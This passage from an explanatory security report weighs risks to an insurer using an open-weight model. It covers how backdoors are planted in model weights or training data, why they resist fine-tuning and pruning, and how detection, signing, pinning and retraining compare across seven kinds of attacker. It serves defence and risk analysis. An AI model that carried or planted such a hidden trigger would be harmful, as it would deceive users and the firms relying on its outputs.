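Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left the backdoors almost intact in the experiments by Boisvert and colleagues. Adversarial training, which deliberately provokes bad behaviour and trains the model out of it, made backdoors harder to detect in a 2024 study cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a more targeted version, which disturbs the model's activations instead of its inputs, improved removal in the models tested. The paper still advises against relying on ordinary safety training.

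Another approach is to prune the model, deleting parts of it in the hope of damaging the backdoor more than the rest. Hughes and colleagues tested this on models with a backdoor that switched off their refusals. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, cut the backdoor's success rate from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. With a backdoor that made answers negative, pruning half the model damaged its knowledge about as much as it damaged the backdoor. Removing 90% reduced the knowledge score to the level of guessing, while the backdoor became stronger.

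Reese and colleagues call complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be sure that nothing remains. An insurer that finds a backdoor in Tern would do better to replace the model than to repair it. The replacement should be a version that predates the tampering or a model from another provider, since a newer version from Calder may have been trained on the same poisoned data.

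### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose 1% of models like Tern contain a backdoor and a test never raises a false alarm. Among 10,000 such models, 100 have a backdoor. The value of a clean result depends on how many of those 100 the test catches.

| Share of corrupt models caught | Corrupt models that pass | All models that pass | Chance that a passing model is corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
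| 90% | 10 | 9,910 | 0.1% |

If p is the share of corrupt models and d the share of those that the test catches, the chance in the last column is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). The weaker test lowers the insurer's risk from 1% to only about 0.9%, while the stronger test lowers it to about 0.1%. A file scanner catches none of the backdoors in the weights, so a clean scan leaves that risk at 1%.

The detection rate, d, is hard to know for the attacks that the insurer faces. Microsoft's scanner caught 87.8% of the backdoors with a fixed reply, which would reduce a 1% risk to about 0.12%. If only half of real backdoors were of that kind and the scanner missed the rest, a clean result would leave a risk of about 0.56%. A second test helps only if it catches backdoors that the first one misses.

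False alarms matter more when corrupt models are rare. Among 10,000 models, 100 of them corrupt, a test that catches 90% of corrupt models and flags 1% of honest ones will flag 90 corrupt models and 99 honest ones. The insurer could investigate one such result, but with the same false-alarm rate, Hugging Face would wrongly flag more than 32,000 of its 3.27 million public models.

### What users do in practice

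These controls protect only the people who use them. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public GitHub code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database had flagged. They found references to 3,757 of the models (22.1%), spread over 5,040 code repositories. Some flagged models were also the basis for a total of 419 derived models.

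The scanner may flag a model because its file could run code, even if the code in it is harmless. The flagged model with the most references was one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. A reference to a model doesn't prove that anyone loads it. The scanner also doesn't look for poisoned training data, so the study doesn't measure how many people use models with a backdoor in the weights.

The researchers then analysed 1,156 Python files to see how projects handle the flagged models. In the recurring patterns, they found no code that checked a model's hash or verified who had published it. Some projects had conditions around the loading step, but used them to choose which model to load or whether to download it again. The method picks out the most common patterns, so it could have missed a few projects that make these checks. A company might also check its models in a separate system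 before the code runs.

Nguyen and colleagues examined how projects loaded 289 of the flagged models. In 272 places, the code used a function that offered no protection against malicious pickles. In another 261, protection was available but the developer had left it out or switched it off. Some of these 261 may still be protected, because the count includes code that doesn't mention PyTorch's safe mode, which is now the default. But in 48 places, the developer had explicitly allowed the model to run its own Python code.

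## Comparing the risks and deciding where defences go

An insurer with a limited security budget has to decide which of the seven attackers to guard against first. The two tables below compare the attackers and mark the basis for each judgement: I for incidents (real attacks, leaks and disclosed flaws), E for experiments, and R for reasoning alone.

| Attacker | Access | Cost to the attacker | Known frequency |
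|---|---|---|---|
| Whole provider | Data, training, tests and signing key (R) | Little technical effort (E), but its good name is at risk (R) | No confirmed case (I) |
| Lone employee | Part of the provider's access (I) | Little technical effort (E), but possible dismissal or prison (I) | A few cases of sabotage, none confirmed in released weights (I) |
| Thief of a publisher's account | Every model the account can change (I) | A search for exposed tokens (I) | Leaked tokens are common (I), but nobody knows how often thieves use them |
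| Intruder in the repository | Possibly many providers' files (R) | Thousands of attempts in July 2026 (I) | Few known break-ins, and no altered public model found in July (I) |
| Impersonator | Its own uploads (I) | A free account and a copied description (I) | Several campaigns in 2026 (I) |
| Unknown uploader | Its own uploads (I) | A free account and some help from an AI model (I) | At least three attackers found in November 2026 (I) |
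| Exploiter of loading software | The user's machine (I) | Finding a flaw, which AI has made easier (E) | Many flaws, few known attacks (I) |

| Attacker | Reach | Time to discovery | Ease of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole provider | Everyone who uses its models (R) | Unknown, perhaps never (E) | Hard, and the provider may not cooperate (R) |
| Lone employee | The same (R) | About four months in one disputed account (I) | Hard, though the provider would help (R) |
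| Thief of a publisher's account | Anyone who downloads before the owner notices (R) | Depends on how closely the owner watches (R) | The owner restores the files, but old copies remain (R) |
| Intruder in the repository | Possibly the users of many providers (R) | Two days after reaching production systems in July (I) | Easier if providers kept their own hashes (R) |
| Impersonator | From 108 to 28,412 downloads for single fakes, with higher counts in doubt (I) | Three days in one case (I) | The page goes quickly, but new fakes appear (I) |
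| Unknown uploader | About 490 downloads per model in one scan (I) | From the same day to at least four days (I) | One file survived on another site (I) |
| Exploiter of loading software | Users of the flawed version, whichever model they choose (R) | About six months for one serious flaw (I) | Slow, with 23% of downloads still vulnerable nearly three months after that fix (I) |

The evidence is strongest for the attackers with the smallest reach. The figure of 490 comes from Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face. The provider and its staff could reach far more people, but nearly every entry about reach and recall for them is based on reasoning.

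Recalling a corrupt model is hard whether the attacker is an insider or an outsider, because removing the model's page doesn't remove the copies. Nguyen and colleagues found references to one flagged text classifier, which had more than 655,000 downloads, in 449 code repositories, 24 models that others had fine-tuned from it, and 82 public applications on Hugging Face. Five projects shipped it inside ready-made container images. The flag isn't evidence of tampering, but a corrupt model could spread in the same ways.

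### A small number of models get most of the downloads

How far an attack reaches depends heavily on which model the attacker corrupts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's records of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. The 200 most downloaded models from each week, 2,875 in all, made up about one in 300 of the models studied but accounted for 49.6% of downloads.

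Concentration fell after 2022, when hobbyists and volunteer groups began adapting image models in large numbers, and rose again in 2025. Among models less than a year old, DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14% of downloads. Three groups that convert other people's models into more convenient formats (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) had more than 22%. Like the hobbyist who compresses Tern, these groups handle models after the original provider releases them and before a great many users download them, though nothing suggests that any of the three has tampered with one.

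Downloads of language models look even more concentrated. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent models and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of these downloads, or 46%. In February 2026, Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads, compared with 71.2 million for the next eight developers combined.

Longpre and colleagues found that Qwen had only 4.6% of recent downloads, a tenth of Lambert and Brand's later figure. They counted each user at most once a day and included image and speech models. Lambert and Brand counted every file request, left out most models other than language models, and covered a further half-year in which Qwen's total nearly tripled. An estimate of how many people a corrupt Qwen model would reach could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten, even before any assumptions about the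 attacker.

Download counts can overstate or understate a model's use. Lambert and Brand note that automated tests inflate them, especially for small models, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it from its own computers counts as a single download. But use also appears concentrated when measured by links to applications. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) reports that among models linked to public applications on Hugging Face, the top 10% have 79.8% of the links.

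The concentration of use in popular models helps defenders as well as attackers. A behavioural test that wrongly flags 1% of untampered models is impractical for the whole of Hugging Face, but across the 2,875 most popular models it would raise only about 29 false alarms, few enough for people to investigate by hand.

### An expected-harm calculation

A rough way to compare a frequent small attack with a rare large one is to multiply how often it succeeds by how far it spreads:

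expected affected downloads per year = successful compromises per year × downloads before discovery

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose strangers publish 60 malicious models a year, and each gets 100 downloads a day for five days before the repository removes it. That makes 60 × 500 = 30,000 affected downloads a year. Now suppose somebody tampers with a popular model that gets 200,000 downloads a day, and nobody discovers the change for 30 days. The corrupted version gets 6,000,000 downloads. If this happens once in 200 years, the expected number of affected downloads is 6,000,000 ÷ 200 = 30,000 a year, the same as for the strangers' models.

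Six million downloads in a month is realistic for a popular model. In Lambert and Brand's data, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads between them in February 2026, or about 5.5 million each. The frequency of once in 200 years was chosen to make the two risks equal, so that changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter. No comparable data supports it.

| Change to the example | Malicious uploads | Tampered popular model | Larger risk |
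|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 30,000 | Equal |
| Repository removes uploads after one day | 6,000 | 30,000 | Popular model |
| Tampering discovered after 3 days | 30,000 | 3,000 | Uploads |
| Tampering discovered after a year | 30,000 | 365,000 | Popular model |
| Tampering once in 20 years | 30,000 | 300,000 | Popular model |
| Tampering once in 2,000 years | 30,000 | 3,000 | Uploads |

Scans can at least provide estimates of the number of malicious uploads and their downloads. For the popular model, both the frequency of tampering and the time to discovery are guesses, and each could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The ranking depends on their product, which is the average time per year that the model is corrupt and undiscovered. At these download rates, tampering is the larger risk whenever that time exceeds 0.15 days, or about three and a half hours.

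The formula also leaves out differences in how much harm each download causes. Suppose one in 100 downloads of a malicious upload leads to a stolen password, costing the victim $2,000. The average harm is $20 per download, or $600,000 a year. A garage backdoor harms only users who process claims from that garage. If one in 10,000 downloads of the popular model is by such a user, who loses $50,000, the average is $5 per download and the yearly total is $150,000. If the share is one in 1,000, the total is $1.5 million, and the popular model becomes the larger risk again.

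Averages don't show how the damage is spread over time. The 60 uploads do a similar amount of damage every year, while the tampered model does none in most years and then affects millions of downloads in a month. A regulator or an insurance company might reasonably spend more on preventing the rare event than its average suggests, because so many victims would suffer at once.

### Why incident counts can't settle the question

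In the example, the chance of a decade passing without any tampered popular model is about 95% (0.995^10). So the lack of confirmed cases is what one would expect if the risk were as large as that of malicious uploads.

The record is also biased towards malicious code. A program that steals passwords has to contact the attacker and contains instructions that a scanner can recognise. A backdoor in the weights leaves neither clue. Even the malicious models in the PickleBall tests came almost entirely from earlier scans. If attackers made ten code attacks and ten backdoors, and defenders found 90% of the code attacks but only 10% of the backdoors, the record would contain nine code attacks and one backdoor.

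The known insider cases are similarly biased towards tampering that is easy to notice. The sabotage at ByteDance and the change to Grok both caused obvious disturbances, but a rule that only one garage could trigger would not.

How much a clean record proves also depends on how many providers it covers. Suppose 100 well-known providers have each published models for five years, and somebody would have discovered any corrupted release. If each provider had a 0.6% chance of tampering in a given year, the chance of seeing no cases in those 500 provider-years would be about 5% (0.994^500). A clean record therefore makes higher rates unlikely, but a 0.6% rate would still mean a case every 20 months on average across the group. If people discover only one corrupted release in ten, the same record is compatible with six cases a year.

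### Reasons why insiders may still be rare

None of this means that provider tampering is common. A large provider's business depends on trust, and it could lose far more from a single proven backdoor than it gained from it. The published weights would be permanent evidence that any competitor or security researcher could examine.

Employees face legal penalties too, as the prison sentence in the Beijing sabotage case shows. An employee who plants a backdoor also risks a colleague noticing it at any time while the model is in use, or someone tracing the examples back to them.

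Insiders and outside attackers usually have easier ways to do harm than hiding a trigger in a model. A dishonest employee who wants money can copy confidential data and sell it. A provider that wants to slant what its model writes about politics can train that slant into every answer and describe it as editorial policy. An outsider who only wants passwords can open a free account.

These arguments are persuasive for established companies acting in their own commercial interest. They are weaker if a government can order a provider to cooperate, or if an employee is secretly working for somebody else. They hardly apply to a person with no employer or colleagues who publishes popular conversions of other people's models under a pseudonym. Apart from the legal cases, the arguments rest on reasoning about motives, and nobody has measured how much any of these factors lowers the rate of tampering.

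### Which defence works against which attacker

The next table shows how well each of eight defences works against the seven attackers. "Stops" means the defence prevents the harm if the people responsible set it up before the attack and use it properly. "Limits" means it blocks some of the attacker's methods or reduces the damage. In independent retraining, the insurer, or someone it trusts, trains a model again from the original data and uses the result instead of the published weights.

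| Attacker | Internal approval | Signing | Pinning | Safe formats | Scanning | Confinement | Behavioural tests | Independent retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole provider | Nothing | Nothing | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Lone employee | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Thief of a publisher's account | Nothing | Stops | Stops | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Stops |
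| Intruder in the repository | Nothing | Stops | Stops | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Stops |
| Impersonator | Nothing | Stops | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Stops |
| Unknown uploader | Nothing | Nothing | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Stops |
| Exploiter of loading software | Nothing | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Nothing | Limits |

The columns for safe formats, scanning, confinement and behavioural tests barely change from one attacker to the next, because how well these defences work depends on what a release contains, not on who made it. Behavioural tests check only for backdoors, so they don't stop an attacker who exploits the loading software.

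Several of the other entries are open to dispute:

- **Signing against a thief or an intruder.** It stops them only if Calder's signing key is out of their reach. The entry drops to "limits" if the repository vouches for the signer's identity, or if an intruder can alter a draft before Calder signs it.
- **Signing against an impersonator.** The entry assumes that the insurer already knows which key is Calder's.
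- **Pinning against a whole provider.** A pin keeps out a backdoor that Calder adds later, but preserves one that was there when the insurer tested the model. Someone who thinks providers plan their attacks from the start would write "nothing" here.
- **Pinning against an impersonator.** It defeats an attacker who takes over an abandoned name. An insurer that chose a look-alike model in the first place has merely pinned the fake.
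- **Internal approval against a lone employee.** Approval can stop an employee from swapping the finished file. It's much less reliable against 100 false claims that look like all the others.
- **Independent retraining against a provider or employee.** Retraining removes anything an attacker did to the weights afterwards, but if the poisoned examples are in the data, the new model learns the same rule. Against the attackers it is said to stop, the data and code also have to come from a clean source.

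Independent retraining is seldom available, though it looks strong in the table. Longpre and colleagues report that by 2025 only about 39% of Hugging Face downloads were of models whose training data was disclosed and available, down from 79.3% in 2022. For most of the rest, the insurer couldn't repeat the training even if it could afford the computers.

No defence in the table stops a dishonest provider or a lone employee. A user can combine several defences to limit what either can do, or avoid depending on that provider.

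### The case for securing files and loaders first

One argument for securing files and loading software first is that criminals have already attacked them. They have put malicious programs in shared models, stolen secrets through corrupt packages and tried to exploit flaws in template processing. Another argument is that remedies exist, and anyone can test them by checking whether the malicious file still runs.

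A single fix also protects many people. When PyTorch made its safe mode the default, even users who had never heard of pickle became safer after upgrading. The defence works equally well against a stranger, a thief or an employee, because it doesn't depend on who made the file. *MEASER* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of Hugging Face models affected by the 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python at more than 6,000. Fixing that one library was far quicker than examining each model would have been.

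The weakness of this case is that it favours problems that are easy to see and leaves the garage backdoor untouched.

### The case for guarding against providers first

The first argument for the opposite view is that a backdoor in a widely used base model might survive in thousands of models published under other names. A few providers supply a large share of all downloads, and other developers build on their models. In February 2026, 69% of the new fine-tuned models and adaptations that Lambert and Brand tracked were built on Qwen models.

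Defenders can do less the later they act. Tests on finished weights miss many backdoors, and some backdoors are provably undetectable, whereas the provider can record every training example and who added it. Tan and colleagues rank the provider as the most serious threat for a related reason, its full access to the model, though they base this ranking on reasoning about effort rather than on incidents.

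One argument against a large programme of controls is that no established provider has been caught releasing corrupted weights, so the programme might protect against something that hardly ever happens. The argument for controls is also strongest when a provider is dishonest as a whole, but they help least in that case because the provider will approve its own backdoor.

The two sides disagree mainly about how often providers or their staff tamper with models, and how long it takes anyone to notice. Better detection would help settle both questions. If researchers tested the few thousand most popular models with the best available methods and found nothing, that would strengthen the case for defending files and loaders first, though only for the kinds of backdoor those methods can detect.

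In practice they can agree on much of this. Both have reason to support signing and pinning for popular models, since a thief or intruder who replaces such a model can reach the same users as its provider. Both would also keep passwords away from the machine that runs a model. The programmers who fix a loader are rarely the people who would review Calder's training data, so most organisations don't have to choose between the two tasks. A user with one security engineer does have to choose, as does a funder deciding which research to support.

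### Excluding providers from one country

Governments can also exclude certain providers altogether. On 20 November 2026 the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It compares these models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid $5 billion to remove it.

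Much of the report is about economics. One of its five findings deals with the models' own security and behaviour, which it says may differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The other four cover how widely companies use the models, why they choose them, how Chinese developers allegedly copied American models' abilities, and Beijing's strategy of making other countries dependent.

The chairs make 12 recommendations. According to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), these include a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and an American programme to build open-weight alternatives. The chairs also want a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb,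 DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that the ban would cover federal systems, with a narrow process for exceptions. The Department of Homeland Security already banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies in October, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

The three companies that the committees examined (Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor) didn't immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. Others objected during the investigation. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 American startups wrote to the Trump administration in July asking for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. They said a ban would kill hundreds of young companies and hand the market to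 Anthropic and OpenAI. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned of higher costs for American companies and consumers. The startups and the newspaper both have an interest in the outcome, but the chairs accept part of the startups' argument. Their report cites a recent ranking in which the best American open-weight model is tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

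Excluding DeepSeek's models protects a federal agency from any backdoor that DeepSeek, one of its employees or the Chinese government put in them, which nothing in the table above can do. That's a serious advantage for an agency that fears government pressure on a developer and can't test for its effects.

A ban works only if the agency knows what it is running. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Bot Mutiny quotes the report as saying this became public "only after an independent developer identified the underlying model". A ban on Moonshot by name would have missed Composer 2. The chairs make the same point about models that companies adapt and rename, so the bill of materials may matter more than the ban. It would also help an agency that had banned nobody to find every product containing a model that turned out to be corrupt.

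Replacing models may be easier than the comparison with Huawei suggests, because replacing a file requires no work on masts, although all the copies have to be found. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models at meaningful cost. The company estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system would take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

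The committees say that running a Chinese model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. Hosting it there doesn't change what the model learned in training.

A ban would not affect most of the seven attackers. A dishonest employee can work for an American provider. Thieves can steal an American company's token, and intruders in the repository can reach models from every country. Impersonators have already copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter, and the corrupt LiteLLM package would have stolen an insurer's passwords whichever model the insurer used. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from an American company's own test. A ban could even increase the reach of some attacks by moving users to fewer models.

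Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, put the Chinese share of downloads from the site at 41%, the same figure the committees use. If those users moved to a handful of American models, each model would become a more valuable target, and the permitted providers would need stronger controls than they have now.

### Priorities for each role

Only providers can stop their own employees, so Calder should begin by separating the people who train Tern from the people who publish it, and keep a log that neither group can edit. It should then sign every file in the release with a key that isn't tied to its repository account. A small company can afford both measures. A provider whose models have millions of downloads should also require approval for changes to training data and record who made each one. Providers of any size should guard against leaked tokens, because a thief who finds one can bypass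 all the internal reviews.

**Repositories** can remove some risks for everybody. The simplest step is never to reissue an abandoned account name. A repository should also scan a model again whenever any file changes, including the chat template, because the Mir2k account added its instructions days after the upload. No employee or service account should be able to alter stored models alone. Because downloads are so concentrated, the most demanding checks belong on the few thousand most popular models and on the groups that repackage them. When a model turns out to be malicious, the repository could remove its page and also warn the accounts that downloaded it.

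**Maintainers of loading software** protect people who take no precautions, so their default settings matter more than their advice. Their software should treat a model's configuration as untrusted, check for custom code at the moment it would run, and process templates in restricted mode. By default, it could also record a file's hash at the first download and warn if the file later changes. Security fixes need an immediate, clear public notice, which the Transformers fix in March didn't get. Because attackers may target the package itself, maintainers need two-person approval and signing for their own releases.

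**An ordinary user**, such as a student running a small model at home, can get most of the benefit by downloading from the provider's own page, choosing safetensors, keeping the loading software up to date and refusing custom Python code unless there's a good reason to accept it. Running unfamiliar models on an account or machine without saved passwords also helps. Searching for backdoors isn't worth the student's time, because the available tests are unreliable and a hidden rule about one garage's repair bills would do the student no harm.

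**A high-stakes user** has to assume that someone could have deliberately made the model give wrong answers. The insurer should do everything an ordinary user does, then require Calder's signature, keep its own copy of the version it tested, and run Tern in a container that can reach only what it needs. It should test the cases from which a fraudster would gain most, starting with the names of garages. For large claims, it could run a second model from an unrelated provider and send disagreements to a person. A claim that exploits a backdoor in Tern would then escape this review only if the second model also got it wrong. This protection depends on the two models not sharing a base model, so the insurer would need to ask about that. However well Tern performs, somebody should compare what the company pays each garage from month to month, because that check works even if every test of the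 model has missed the backdoor.
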